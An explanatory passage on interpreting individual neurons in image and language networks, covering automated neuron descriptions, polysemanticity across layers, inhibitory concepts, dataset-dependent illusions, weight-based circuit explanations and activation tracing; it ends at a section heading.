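Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, improved the procedure mainly by generating more candidates. Their explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron, and they used a simulator trained for the task to pick the best. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, a variation on the formula used so far, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each neuron therefore got separate descriptions for its strongly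 positive and strongly negative activations. For example, one neuron's activations are most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. When an ordinary language model replaced the specially trained simulator, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the scores depended heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that a specially trained simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to a person. Their 0.61 is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.151, because the model, the texts and the simulator all differed.

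The average score of descriptions based on inputs falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores form two separate groups, one of neurons the method describes well and one of neurons it describes badly, so the average for these layers is not typical of either group.

The pattern differs in other networks. *CoSy* (2024) tested several description methods on ResNet18, an image classifier, and generally found better descriptions in later layers. A plausible reason is that late layers are close to the classifier's list of object categories, which all have names, while English has few words for the textures that earlier layers detect. *SAEExplainer* (2026) described SAE latents instead of neurons in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Its descriptions were best 30% of the way through the model and were worse at the halfway point. In later layers, they again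 predicted well which inputs activate a latent, but became steadily worse at predicting the latent's effect on the output.

So the decline in GPT-2 XL is not universal, and may be due as much to that model and that explainer as to depth.

### Logical combinations and lists

A single phrase is a poor fit for a neuron such as k = ReLU(c + d), which is active for both cars and dogs. One remedy is to describe neurons with logical combinations of concepts. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas did this for image networks in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), using images in which every region already had concept labels. They mapped where each neuron was strongly active, then combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, searching for the formula whose regions best matched the map. They measured the match by dividing the area shared by the map and the formula's regions by the total area the two covered.

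Searching over formulas can improve the description of the wheel detector g, from the network with three inputs. Suppose all eight combinations of wheel, fur and clock are equally common, and we count pictures instead of areas. Neuron g is active for five of the combinations. "Wheel" matches four of those five and no others, so its fit is 4/5. The formula "wheel OR (fur AND clock)" matches all five and no others, so its fit is 1. The search would find the fur-and-clock exception, which doesn't appear among the strongest activations, provided that "fur" and "clock" are among the labelled concepts and some pictures contain both.

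With language models, researchers now mostly give each neuron several descriptions. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, instead of only the texts that activate it most. An algorithm sorts the texts into five groups by content, and a language model describes each group. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include both quantities and indefinite articles.

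To test a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compare them with 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than an unrelated one does, so chance is 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64. But PRISM had five attempts at each neuron, and the average over all five was 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best description scored 0.71 and the average was 0.52, barely above chance. PRISM seems to find a good description more often than OpenAI's method, but many of its other descriptions are weak.

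PRISM also fixes the number of descriptions in advance, so even a monosemantic neuron gets five, which should resemble one another. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. One language model writes broad descriptions of the top texts, another splits them into single conditions, and a clustering step groups conditions that mean roughly the same thing. A final model rewrites a representative description from each group up to five times, and after each attempt it receives feedback on how well the description predicted the activations.

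The table gives the score after rewriting, followed by the average number of meanings per neuron, at four depths.

| Model and layers | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (5, 10, 20, 31) | 0.508; 5.05 | 0.390; 5.53 | 0.516; 4.70 | 0.411; 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B (5, 9, 18, 25) | 0.663; 2.48 | 0.620; 2.49 | 0.619; 2.22 | 0.550; 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B (5, 9, 18, 25) | 0.589; 2.29 | 0.567; 2.37 | 0.562; 2.26 | 0.574; 2.42 |

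Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, compared with the same system without this last step rather than with a rival method. Liu and colleagues write that neurons become more polysemantic in deeper layers, but their counts of meanings are roughly flat across layers, and in Llama the last layer has the fewest.

Counts of a neuron's "meanings" need some caution, because a neuron can have several by this measure without being polysemantic in the usual sense. For example, one neuron in layer 5 of Llama responds to the names of American university towns, such as Corvallis and Rolla. Transluce's method covers it with one description. NeuronScope gives it three: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and populated places anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two.

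### Concepts that lower a neuron's activation

All these methods start from inputs that activate the neuron strongly, so they reveal almost nothing about negative weights. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s − t), where s is a signal for Irish setters and t is a signal for the snouts of spaniels. Its top images show setters, and "Irish setter" would be a natural description. The images contain no spaniel snouts, so they don't show that a spaniel snout would turn the neuron off. For a first-layer neuron, a picture of the weights would show what turns it off, because the picture includes the negative weights.

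Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. They find such concepts by looking for the image patches that give the lowest pre-activation. They use the pre-activation because, after ReLU, an image that suppresses the neuron gives the same activation as an irrelevant one.

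They tested this in the last layer before the classifier in three image networks. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activate it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
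| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches reduced activation by about two thirds in VGG19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50, while a random patch made little difference. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer. In ResNet-50, the suppressing patches often came from classes closely related to the one the neuron helps to recognise. For example, features of the Leonberger, another dog breed, suppress one neuron that supports "Border Collie". Hesse and colleagues examined this pattern by eye and did not measure how common it is.

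The NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas doesn't solve the same problem. "NOT blue" means only that the neuron's active regions rarely coincided with blue ones in the dataset, so blue may have no effect on the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that a formula excluded, activations fell no further than with random patches. In VGG19, the averages were 2.51 and 2.53.

Overlooking the absence of a feature can cause errors in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions on data in which every benign image contained a colourful patch. A standard correction stopped the network from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When they put patches on the malignant images instead, the network classified only 17% of those images correctly. Also correcting for the missing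 patch raised this to 43%.

### Are deeper neurons more polysemantic?

A neuron can get a poor one-line description because it responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts, or because it has a single meaning that nobody has a word for. How well a method describes a layer's neurons is therefore not a measure of how many meanings they have. Several studies have tried to measure polysemanticity itself at different depths, and their results look contradictory.

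Researchers who went through InceptionV1's neurons one by one, looking at generated images and top photographs, judged the later layers to be more polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, the 2025 study that clusters image patches, found that later layers of ResNet-50 also scored substantially higher on a polysemanticity index. The index multiplies three scores for each neuron: how cleanly its top patches separate into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled object categories, and how different the clusters are in meaning according to CLIP. Each score counts only to the extent that it exceeds what chance would produce.

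Part of that trend may come from the formula. An early neuron that responds to two unrelated textures is polysemantic, but neither texture need match an object category, so the second score would be low and would reduce the product. A late neuron that responds to two kinds of object can score high on all three.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found nearly the reverse in language models in 2023. It used sparse probing, which starts from a property of the text, such as being in French, and trains a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, it may be dedicated to the property, but if the classifier needs many neurons and each also responds to other things, the property is probably in superposition. The study probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

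In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences. No neuron was dedicated to a phrase such as "social security", but a weighted combination of these neurons could detect it. The neurons that appeared dedicated to a single feature, such as Python code, were mostly in the middle layers. The study also compared weights and biases with those of toy models known to use superposition. The comparison suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

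Two more recent studies of language models, PRISM and NeuronScope, don't support a trend in either direction. For PRISM, Kopf and colleagues generated five descriptions for each neuron and measured how similar they were to each other. They did this in an early, a middle and a late layer of four models, using SAE latents instead of neurons in two of them, and found no consistent change with depth.

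| Measurement | Networks | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by hand | InceptionV1 | Unrelated things in the top images | More polysemantic in later layers |
| Polysemanticity index | ResNet-50 | Distinct, nameable clusters of top patches | More polysemantic in later layers |
| Sparse probing and weight statistics | Pythia | Whether properties have their own neurons; signs of superposition | Most superposition in the first quarter |
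| Kopf and colleagues | Four language models | Similarity of five descriptions | No consistent trend |
| Liu and colleagues | Three language models | Number of groups of descriptions | Roughly flat |

Much of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between images and text. The first layers of an image network can do a lot with edges and colour contrasts, and the variety of things to represent grows as later layers build up to objects. A language model starts with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, which combine into a far larger number of common phrases, so its first MLP layers have many more phrases to recognise than neurons. If this explanation is right, superposition is heaviest where a network has the most features to represent per neuron, which is early in language models and late in image networks. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, though it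 fits the toy models.

The rest comes from differences in what the studies measured. Sparse probing can show that a neuron separates French from other languages, but it tests only the properties on the researchers' list, and the neuron might also respond to something not on it. PRISM instead describes whatever appears in the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, so it could easily find several themes in a neuron that sparse probing had identified as dedicated to one property.

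The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show that deeper neurons are generally more or less polysemantic. Any such claim has to be about a specific type of network and a specific measurement.

### Weaker activations

The 20 texts that activate a neuron most strongly show only a tiny part of what it does. Choi and colleagues used these texts because earlier work had found them informative. But sometimes the neurons that mattered for a model's behaviour had activations well below the top range, where the description might not apply. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. Kopf and colleagues found that PRISM's descriptions worked about as well as usual for the top quarter of activations, and worse below that.

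Descriptions based on top activations are also easy to manipulate, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes in reviewing earlier work. It recommends explaining the whole range of a neuron's activations. This is harder because lower activations tend to come from many more kinds of input, and if the neuron is in superposition, much of this lower range may be interference. A label such as "bible" is safest as a description of strong activations only.

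### Other datasets

A neuron's top texts can come only from the texts that researchers search, so a description based on one dataset can seem convincing but be wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset had a different theme that seemed just as obvious.

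"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion that a neuron encodes a single, simple concept partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of English. If a neuron responds to a complicated mixture of properties, the sentences that activate it most in a set of questions will show the part of the mixture that occurs in questions, and those in a set of novels will show another part. The paper found the same effect for weighted combinations of neurons, so choosing better combinations does not automatically remove it. It mainly recommends testing a description on several datasets. Short excerpts cause a similar problem because they leave out any earlier text that the neuron depends on.

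Another way to check a description is to generate new inputs that fit it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to turn each proposed concept into images, then count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the photographs that activated it most suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When tested, 26% of the generated beard images activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% of the curly coat images.

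In ResNet-50, the average rate was 86% for their method and 58% for the best earlier one. Before computing the average, their method discards concepts that do badly in the test. Without that step, its rate was 73%, a smaller improvement. They tested only the second-to-last layer, where neurons tend to match nameable concepts, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the method works in the middle of a network. The check also depends on the generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from what the generator usually produces, the rate was 75%.

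### Different mechanisms with the same inputs

A description can be right about every input in every dataset and still leave open how the neuron works. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, where x₁ stands for a wheel and x₂ for fur, and two ways to detect a picture that contains both:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
n = ReLU(x₁ − r)

Neuron m adds the wheel and fur signals and applies a threshold. Neuron n starts from the wheel signal and subtracts r, which is active for a wheel without fur. Both m and n are 1 if the picture contains a wheel and fur, and 0 otherwise, so they have the same top pictures, description and score.

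Neurons m and n behave differently if something changes upstream. If r is set to zero, n becomes a plain wheel detector, but m doesn't change. They also respond differently to inputs outside the original range. For a faint wheel and faint fur, with both inputs at 0.5, m is 0 and n is 0.5.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2023. Its method described what a neuron did without explaining the mechanism, so even a high-scoring description could fail badly on unfamiliar texts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, which does not describe how a network produces later representations from earlier ones. More data would reduce the number of surprises, but we can see the difference between m and n directly from their weights.

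## How do the weights into a neuron explain it?

Neurons m and n, the two detectors for a wheel with fur, give the same output for every picture, but their weights differ. In general, if h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations of the upstream neurons, a neuron's pre-activation is

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + c

We can explain a neuron from weights alone by listing the weights into it and describing what each upstream neuron responds to. The weights are the same for every input, so the list also applies to inputs that nobody has tried.

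An upstream neuron with a large positive weight raises the pre-activation when it is active, and one with a large negative weight lowers it. An upstream neuron with a weight near zero has almost no direct effect, even if the two neurons are usually active together. For example, photographs of cars often contain roads, so the images that most activate a car neuron can't show whether it depends on an upstream road neuron. If the weight from the road neuron is zero, the car neuron doesn't depend on it directly.

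The biggest advantage of this approach over looking at top images is that it shows negative weights. In the Irish setter example, ReLU(s − t), the −1 on the spaniel signal is as easy to see as the +1 on the setter signal. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that researchers have studied inhibition far less than excitation. It proposes studying images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at the same time.

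The bias matters too. If a neuron has weights of +1 on two upstream neurons that are each 0 or 1, then with a bias of 0 it is active when either of them is 1, so it computes OR. With a bias of −1, it is active only when both are 1, so it computes AND.

A weight's size means little until we know how active the upstream neuron usually is. If we double a ReLU neuron's bias and all the weights into it, its activation doubles on every input, and halving every weight out of it then keeps the network's output the same. A weight of 2 on a neuron whose activation rarely exceeds 0.1 rarely contributes more than 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 on a neuron whose activation often reaches 3 often contributes 1.5.

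### Cars, circles and dog heads

In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, such as 5 × 5. The later neuron receives the earlier one's activations at several neighbouring positions, and each position has its own weight. The grid therefore shows where activity in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation and where it lowers it.

InceptionV1 has a car detector in one of its middle-to-late layers. Olah and colleagues found that it combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels from the previous layer. In the grid of weights, the positive weights on windows are at the top and those on wheels are at the bottom. The photographs that activate the neuron most would be enough to label it a car detector, but the weights also show which parts of a car matter and where they have to be. We can use this to make predictions that we couldn't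 make from the label alone. A car lying on its roof should activate the neuron less than one on the road, and a shop window above a row of bicycles might activate it a little.

The circle detector depends even more on position. Earlier layers contain curve detectors, each of which responds to a curve at one angle. A circle contains curves at every angle, but so does a tangle of string. The circle detector's weights combine early curve detectors with a cruder circle detector, so that each curve counts where it would lie on a circle. At least on ordinary photographs, the label "circle" would fit a neuron that responded to any jumble of curves almost as well, because most such jumbles in those photographs are circles of some sort.

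The curve detectors, one step earlier in the network, have the same kind of structure. A full curve detector has positive weights on an earlier, simpler curve detector of similar orientation, and those weights form a curve in the grid. Earlier detectors raise the activation where they match the curve's local direction, and those for the opposite orientation lower it.

The dog-head neurons are the most elaborate of these cases. Their circuit spans four layers and combines a left-facing and a right-facing pathway. One pair of neurons in the circuit responds to a head joined to a neck, and its weights restrict that response to heads on the correct side of the neck. In the last step, the positive weights on left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

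The network could have done something much simpler. A neuron with positive weights on eyes, fur and snouts, wherever they appeared, would also respond to dog heads from both sides, and it might have nearly the same top photographs. Only the weights show that InceptionV1 keeps the two cases apart first. (Not entirely apart, since Olah and colleagues mention more direct paths that bypass the left and right neurons.)

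The mutual inhibition between the pathways has a consequence that the label "dog head" hides. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracted the other at full strength, the dog-head neuron would compute

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

which is 1 when only one kind of evidence is present, but 0 when both are equally strong. Olah and colleagues say more cautiously that the circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two things is. Two overlapping dogs that face opposite ways should therefore activate the neuron less than its label suggests.

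Explaining a neuron by its weights also lets us predict what should happen if someone edits the network. According to Olah's slides, when the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A description based only on the images that activate a neuron most would give no reason to expect errors that depend on which way an animal faces.

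### Reading many weights at once

The weights in these examples are readable only because the upstream neurons already have names. The basic technique in *Visualizing Weights* is to choose the upstream neurons with the largest weights and print each one's grid of weights beside an image that was generated to excite that neuron and serves as its name.

Another view combines the weights on all the upstream neurons at each position in the grid and generates one image for the combination. For the car neuron, this produces a grid of small pictures with windows broadly above wheels. The view is compact, but it fails when a position responds to several very different things, because one image has to represent all of them.

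A neuron with several hundred upstream neurons has too many grids for anyone to look at. Often, though, many of the grids resemble one another. Researchers can then factor the weights, which means approximating the weight on upstream neuron i at position p as

m₁(i)·s₁(p) + m₂(i)·s₂(p)

The m's measure how strongly each upstream neuron belongs to each of two groups, and they can't be negative. The s's give each group's weight at each position, and they can be positive or negative. This reduces hundreds of grids to two groups with one grid each.

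*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines the weights into fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, at its own angle. The network could have built these detectors in at least two ways, by combining earlier neurons that already had an angle or by placing angle-free texture detectors side by side. The weights are more consistent with the second. Across all the detectors, the upstream neurons with the strongest connections fall into the same two groups, one for fine texture and one for smooth. In the parts of the receptive field where one group raises a detector's activation, the other lowers it, almost symmetrically.

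The researchers tested the groups on artificial patterns, and each group responded to patterns of the expected fineness, largely regardless of their angle. They found the same two groups in three other image networks. At least one upstream neuron does not quite fit this grouping. It responds to a contrast between two textures, so it already has its own spatial structure, but the weights use it as another fine-texture detector.

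*Visualizing Weights* describes several drawbacks of factoring. A group can itself be polysemantic. For instance, one group in a boundary detector contains detectors for both fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine transitions. The groups also no longer correspond to the units to which the network applies ReLU. Since each neuron gets its own groups, it is harder to combine the explanations of many neurons into a picture of the whole network.

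Sometimes the informative connection is between neurons separated by an intermediate layer. Researchers then estimate "expanded weights" by multiplying the weights of successive layers. They usually do this by calculating how the later neuron would change with the earlier one if every nonlinear function were replaced by the closest linear one. InceptionV1 has narrow layers that compress many signals into a few units to save computation, and these units are often polysemantic. Multiplying through them to the wider layer before them makes the later neuron's inputs easier to interpret.

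In one case the expanded weights were simpler than the direct ones. A neuron that responds to black and white at the centre of its patch takes its strongest input from five neurons that compare black and white with colour. Tracing the weights back one more layer shows that the five together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

The boundary detectors show how this method can fail, because their two opposite arrangements cancel. *Visualizing Weights* suggests some fixes, such as finding the strongest effect the earlier neuron could have on the later one under any conditions, or calculating its effect for one particular image.

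None of these techniques deals with the many small weights. Researchers look at the largest weights because they can't look at all of them, and *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much the rest matter. Small weights could add up to a large effect. If 400 upstream neurons each have a weight of 0.01 and an activation of 1, together they contribute 4, as much as one neuron with a weight of 2 and an activation of 2.

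### Connections through the residual stream

In a transformer, a neuron's weights attach to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. But we can recover a weight between two neurons. Each neuron has an output vector, u, as well as an input vector, w. If an upstream neuron has activation a, it adds a·u to the stream. A later neuron multiplies the stream by its own w, so the upstream neuron contributes

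a × (u·w)

to its pre-activation. The number u·w therefore does the same job as a weight in an image network. For example, in a stream with three coordinates, if u is (1, −2, 0.5) and w is (0.4, −0.3, 2), the connection is 0.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 2. Rotating the stream would change all six of these coordinates but not their product, so the connection is meaningful even though the coordinates aren't.

A neuron can have a great many direct connections from earlier neurons because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, each part of the network can affect any later part, not only the next layer. A neuron in the last of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has direct connections from all 6,400 neurons in each of the 47 layers before it, or 300,800 in total.

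These direct connections are also incomplete, partly because of normalisation. Before an MLP block receives the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. The gain is easy to include. The notes to OpenAI's published neuron data, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, define the strength of a connection as the output vector times the gains times the later input vector. The division is harder to include, because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream at that position. It scales every contribution there by the same factor, which does not change their signs or order. But the factor does not apply to the neuron's bias, so whether the sum is enough to activate the neuron can vary from text to text.

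Attention leaves a bigger gap in this explanation. Suppose a neuron is active on the token "Paris", and a neuron in a later layer responds six words further on because the sentence is about France. The direct connection between the two neurons can't explain this because it links them only at the same token. An attention head has to carry the signal forward. The head's matrices are fixed, so we can calculate how they transform the first neuron's output vector and multiply the result by the later neuron's input vector. But how much of the signal the head carries depends on the text.

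Intermediate layers can also reverse the effect of a direct connection between two neurons. Suppose an upstream neuron with positive activation a has a direct connection of +1 to a later neuron, but also activates an intermediate neuron, ReLU(a), whose connection to the later neuron is −2. The total effect is a − 2a = −a.

In many current models, including Llama, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums and so has two input vectors. An upstream neuron's effect through one sum depends on the value of the other, so no single list of weights describes it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found that the two vectors are nearly at right angles in many neurons, and suggests that such a neuron tests its input for two different things, as a double check.

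Because a neuron has so many connections, splitting its input vector into parts may be more practical than listing upstream neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that breaks a neuron's weight vector into several parts and describes each in ordinary language, much like factoring the weights of an image neuron. Together, the parts closely reproduce the direction of the original vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but this doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are right. For a given token, one can then check which part best matches the contents of the stream.

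### What the first layer of GPT-2 Small allows

The gaps are smallest in the first layer, where no MLP block comes between the neurons and the tokens. There Gibson could reduce hundreds of neurons to fixed contributions from the surrounding tokens, including neuron 704, which separates Commonwealth from American English. To do this, Gibson had to approximate both normalisation and attention.

A head's attention to a token is roughly a factor for the token's position times a factor for the token itself, divided by the total of these products over all the tokens so far. Each token's share therefore depends on all the other tokens. But if a head spreads its attention widely and has only mild preferences among tokens, the total is an average over many tokens and varies little. Gibson therefore measured it on a single calibration text and treated it as a constant for each head. Gibson also assumed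 that the scale of the normalisation before the MLP block depends only on the position and the current token. Splitting each head's attention into position and token factors is a separate approximation, which misplaced only about 5% of the attention.

With these constants in place, every token in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution to each neuron, apart from a factor that depends on distance. Gibson ranked the tokens by the size of their contribution and kept the neurons whose 20th largest contribution was above a threshold. These included neurons for astronomy, religious writing and computer code.

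Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so its discovery came from the weights. A search through the texts that most activate each neuron would have found it only if the dataset contained enough British writing. Using the weights also gives some protection against the illusion that researchers found in BERT, where each dataset suggested a different theme for the same neuron.

The list of contributions also shows that the label "Commonwealth English" is too simple, because the neuron evidently responds to subjects as well as spelling. The tokens that raise its activation include "NHS", "Manchester" and "Isis" alongside spellings such as "behaviour" and "organisation", while those that lower it include "Texas", "GOP" and "marijuana". If an article about baseball in Iowa were written in British English, its spelling would raise the activation and its subject would lower it. Someone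 who had seen only the neuron's top texts could easily miss the effect of subject, because British spelling and British subjects usually occur together.

### Are a neuron's meanings inherited?

A neuron adds up signals from upstream neurons, so its several meanings may come from them. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) propose that a neuron's category is made up of parts of the categories of its precursors, the neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections to it. They offer this explanation of polysemanticity as a complement to superposition, in which a layer spreads its features over many neurons.

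They identify three influences, which correspond to parts of the formula. A token is more likely to activate a neuron strongly if it strongly activates a precursor, if the weight from that precursor is large, and if it activates several precursors at once. The third influence leads to their main prediction, that the most strongly activating tokens should have more in common than moderately activating ones. The most strongly activating tokens belong to several precursors' categories at once, while moderately activating tokens may each belong to just one and so look unrelated.

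The wheel detector g behaves this way on single inputs, because only a wheel activates both of its precursors. The car-and-dog neuron k does not, because its precursors have nothing in common. Even its strongest activations may come from pictures of either cars or dogs.

Pichat and colleagues tested the prediction on the second MLP layer of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation and looked for overlaps with the top 100 tokens of each of the ten first-layer neurons most strongly connected to it. They treated each overlap as a cluster representing one inherited part of the category. They then used the model's embeddings to measure how similar each of the neuron's 100 tokens was to the clusters.

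Of the layer's 6,400 neurons, 614 had enough overlap to analyse. On average, the ten most activating tokens were closer to the clusters than the ten least activating of the 100 (similarity of 0.4265 versus 0.3991). The difference was in the predicted direction for 78% of the neurons, but statistically significant for only 23% individually.

Pichat and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.85 between activation and similarity, but they calculated these on an "average neuron", made by averaging 612 neurons at each activation rank. Averaging removes the differences between neurons, so even a weak shared tendency can produce an almost perfect ordering. The small difference between 0.4265 and 0.3991 better reflects what happens in a single neuron.

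The reported difference in similarity may not be evidence that the precursors matter, because every cluster consists of the neuron's own top tokens. If a neuron's strongest tokens are more alike than its weaker ones, they may be closer to the clusters whether or not the precursors had any effect. The similarity score also appears to compare a token with itself when the token belongs to the cluster. Each neuron's clusters together contain at least 40 different tokens, so a self-comparison of 1 in place of a typical 0.4 could add roughly 0.6/40 = 0.015 to a token's score for each cluster it belongs to. If the strongest tokens belong to clusters and the weakest don't, that is more than half the reported difference.

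A good control would form clusters from the overlap with weakly connected first-layer neurons, or from random selections of the neuron's own top tokens. The reported comparisons are only between strongly activating tokens and weaker ones, so the data are compatible with the proposal but offer it little support. They also cover only a tenth of the neurons in one early layer. The proposal is right that a sum tends to be largest when several of its terms are large at once, but it is still unknown whether the tokens that make this happen usually share a meaning.

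### Does the explanation ever end?

All these explanations rely on labels for the neurons upstream. Explaining a car detector as a combination of wheel and window detectors requires explaining those detectors too, and then the neurons that feed into them.

The chain of explanations is long but finite because a network's layers have an order. Each step goes back at least one layer, and the last step reaches pixels or token embeddings, which need no further label. A circular chain, like that of a dictionary that defines every word by other words, would not explain the neuron.

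The work of explaining a neuron through its upstream neurons grows with the number of neurons and connections, not the number of paths. If every neuron needed five upstream neurons to explain it, tracing back five steps would involve 5⁵ = 3,125 paths. But these paths keep meeting at the same neurons, and each neuron needs explaining only once. For example, circle, spiral and three-dimensional shape detectors all use the same curve detectors.

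Explaining neurons this way is still a lot of work. Olah and colleagues refer to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. GPT-2 XL has about 30 times as many neurons as InceptionV1, and its attention heads need explaining too. The work is harder when an upstream neuron has several meanings, because the weight on it doesn't show which meaning matters.

Researchers don't always follow the chain to the end. Instead, they label the upstream neurons by their inputs, using generated images and the photographs that activate them most, and then read the weights from those neurons into the one they are explaining. This is reasonable if the labels are reliable, but any mistake in them carries over. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to clocks, the explanation of the car neuron is wrong, and researchers can't detect the mistake from the car neuron's own weights.

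The best evidence that errors need not accumulate comes from the curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small Python program that recreates the whole chain by filling in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only the researchers' understanding of how each layer contributes to the next. On artificial curves of many sizes and angles, the resulting neurons responded much like the original ones. If the researchers had seriously misunderstood a step, the reconstruction should have failed. But curves are simple shapes that the network detects early, and no comparable reconstruction exists for the dog-head neurons.

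AI may change how much work it takes to interpret weights. Willison (2026) reports that Takehi, Teoh and colleagues found that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and modify a network's raw weights when given the weights as text. Willison then repeated one of their examples with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. All of a network's weights fit into a prompt only if the network is tiny, but explaining one neuron from its strongest connections takes far fewer numbers.

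## How are the activations a neuron receives traced on a particular input?

On a particular input, each upstream neuron adds its activation times its connecting weight to the neuron's pre-activation, so an inactive upstream neuron contributes nothing, however large its weight.

In a large network, some of the largest weights connect units that are never active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found this in *Circuit Tracing*, in a small language model whose neurons they had replaced with transcoder units, which a separate network learns from data. One unit promotes the names of games, but many of its largest weights connected it to units with no clear link to games. They then ranked the connections by their average contribution on real text, which depends on activations as well as weights. Many of the unrelated units dropped from the top of the list, while a unit for ultimate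 frisbee stayed.

### From weights to contributions

The wheel detector g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) shows what contributions add. Neuron h₁ is active for wheels and fur, and h₂ for wheels and clocks. Two different pictures give g a value of 1:

| Picture | From h₁ | From h₂ | Bias | g | Traced back to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | Wheel +2 |
| Fur and clock | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | Fur +1, clock +1 |

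Tracing g's activation back one step gives the same result for both pictures, because h₁ and h₂ contribute the same amounts to g in each. Tracing back a second step shows that the wheel activates both h₁ and h₂ in the first picture, while in the second the fur activates h₁ and the clock activates h₂. Someone who had labelled g a wheel detector would learn from the second picture's trace that no wheel was involved.

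Tracing over several layers requires the gradient, which is the rate at which one value changes when another changes slightly. Between neighbouring layers, the gradient of a pre-activation with respect to an upstream neuron is simply the weight. Over longer distances, it combines the weights along every path between the two. A unit's contribution to a later value is then

contribution = activation × gradient

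This also works for the two-pixel example, where A = ReLU(p − q), B = ReLU(q − p) and C = ReLU(A + B). Multiplying the weights together failed there because the paths through A and B cancelled out. On an image with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, A is 0.7 and B is 0, so the path through B contributes nothing. The gradient of C is +1 for p and −1 for q, and the contributions are 0.9 and −0.2, which add up to the correct value of 0.7. If q were the brighter pixel, the gradient's signs would be reversed.

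### Freezing the nonlinear parts

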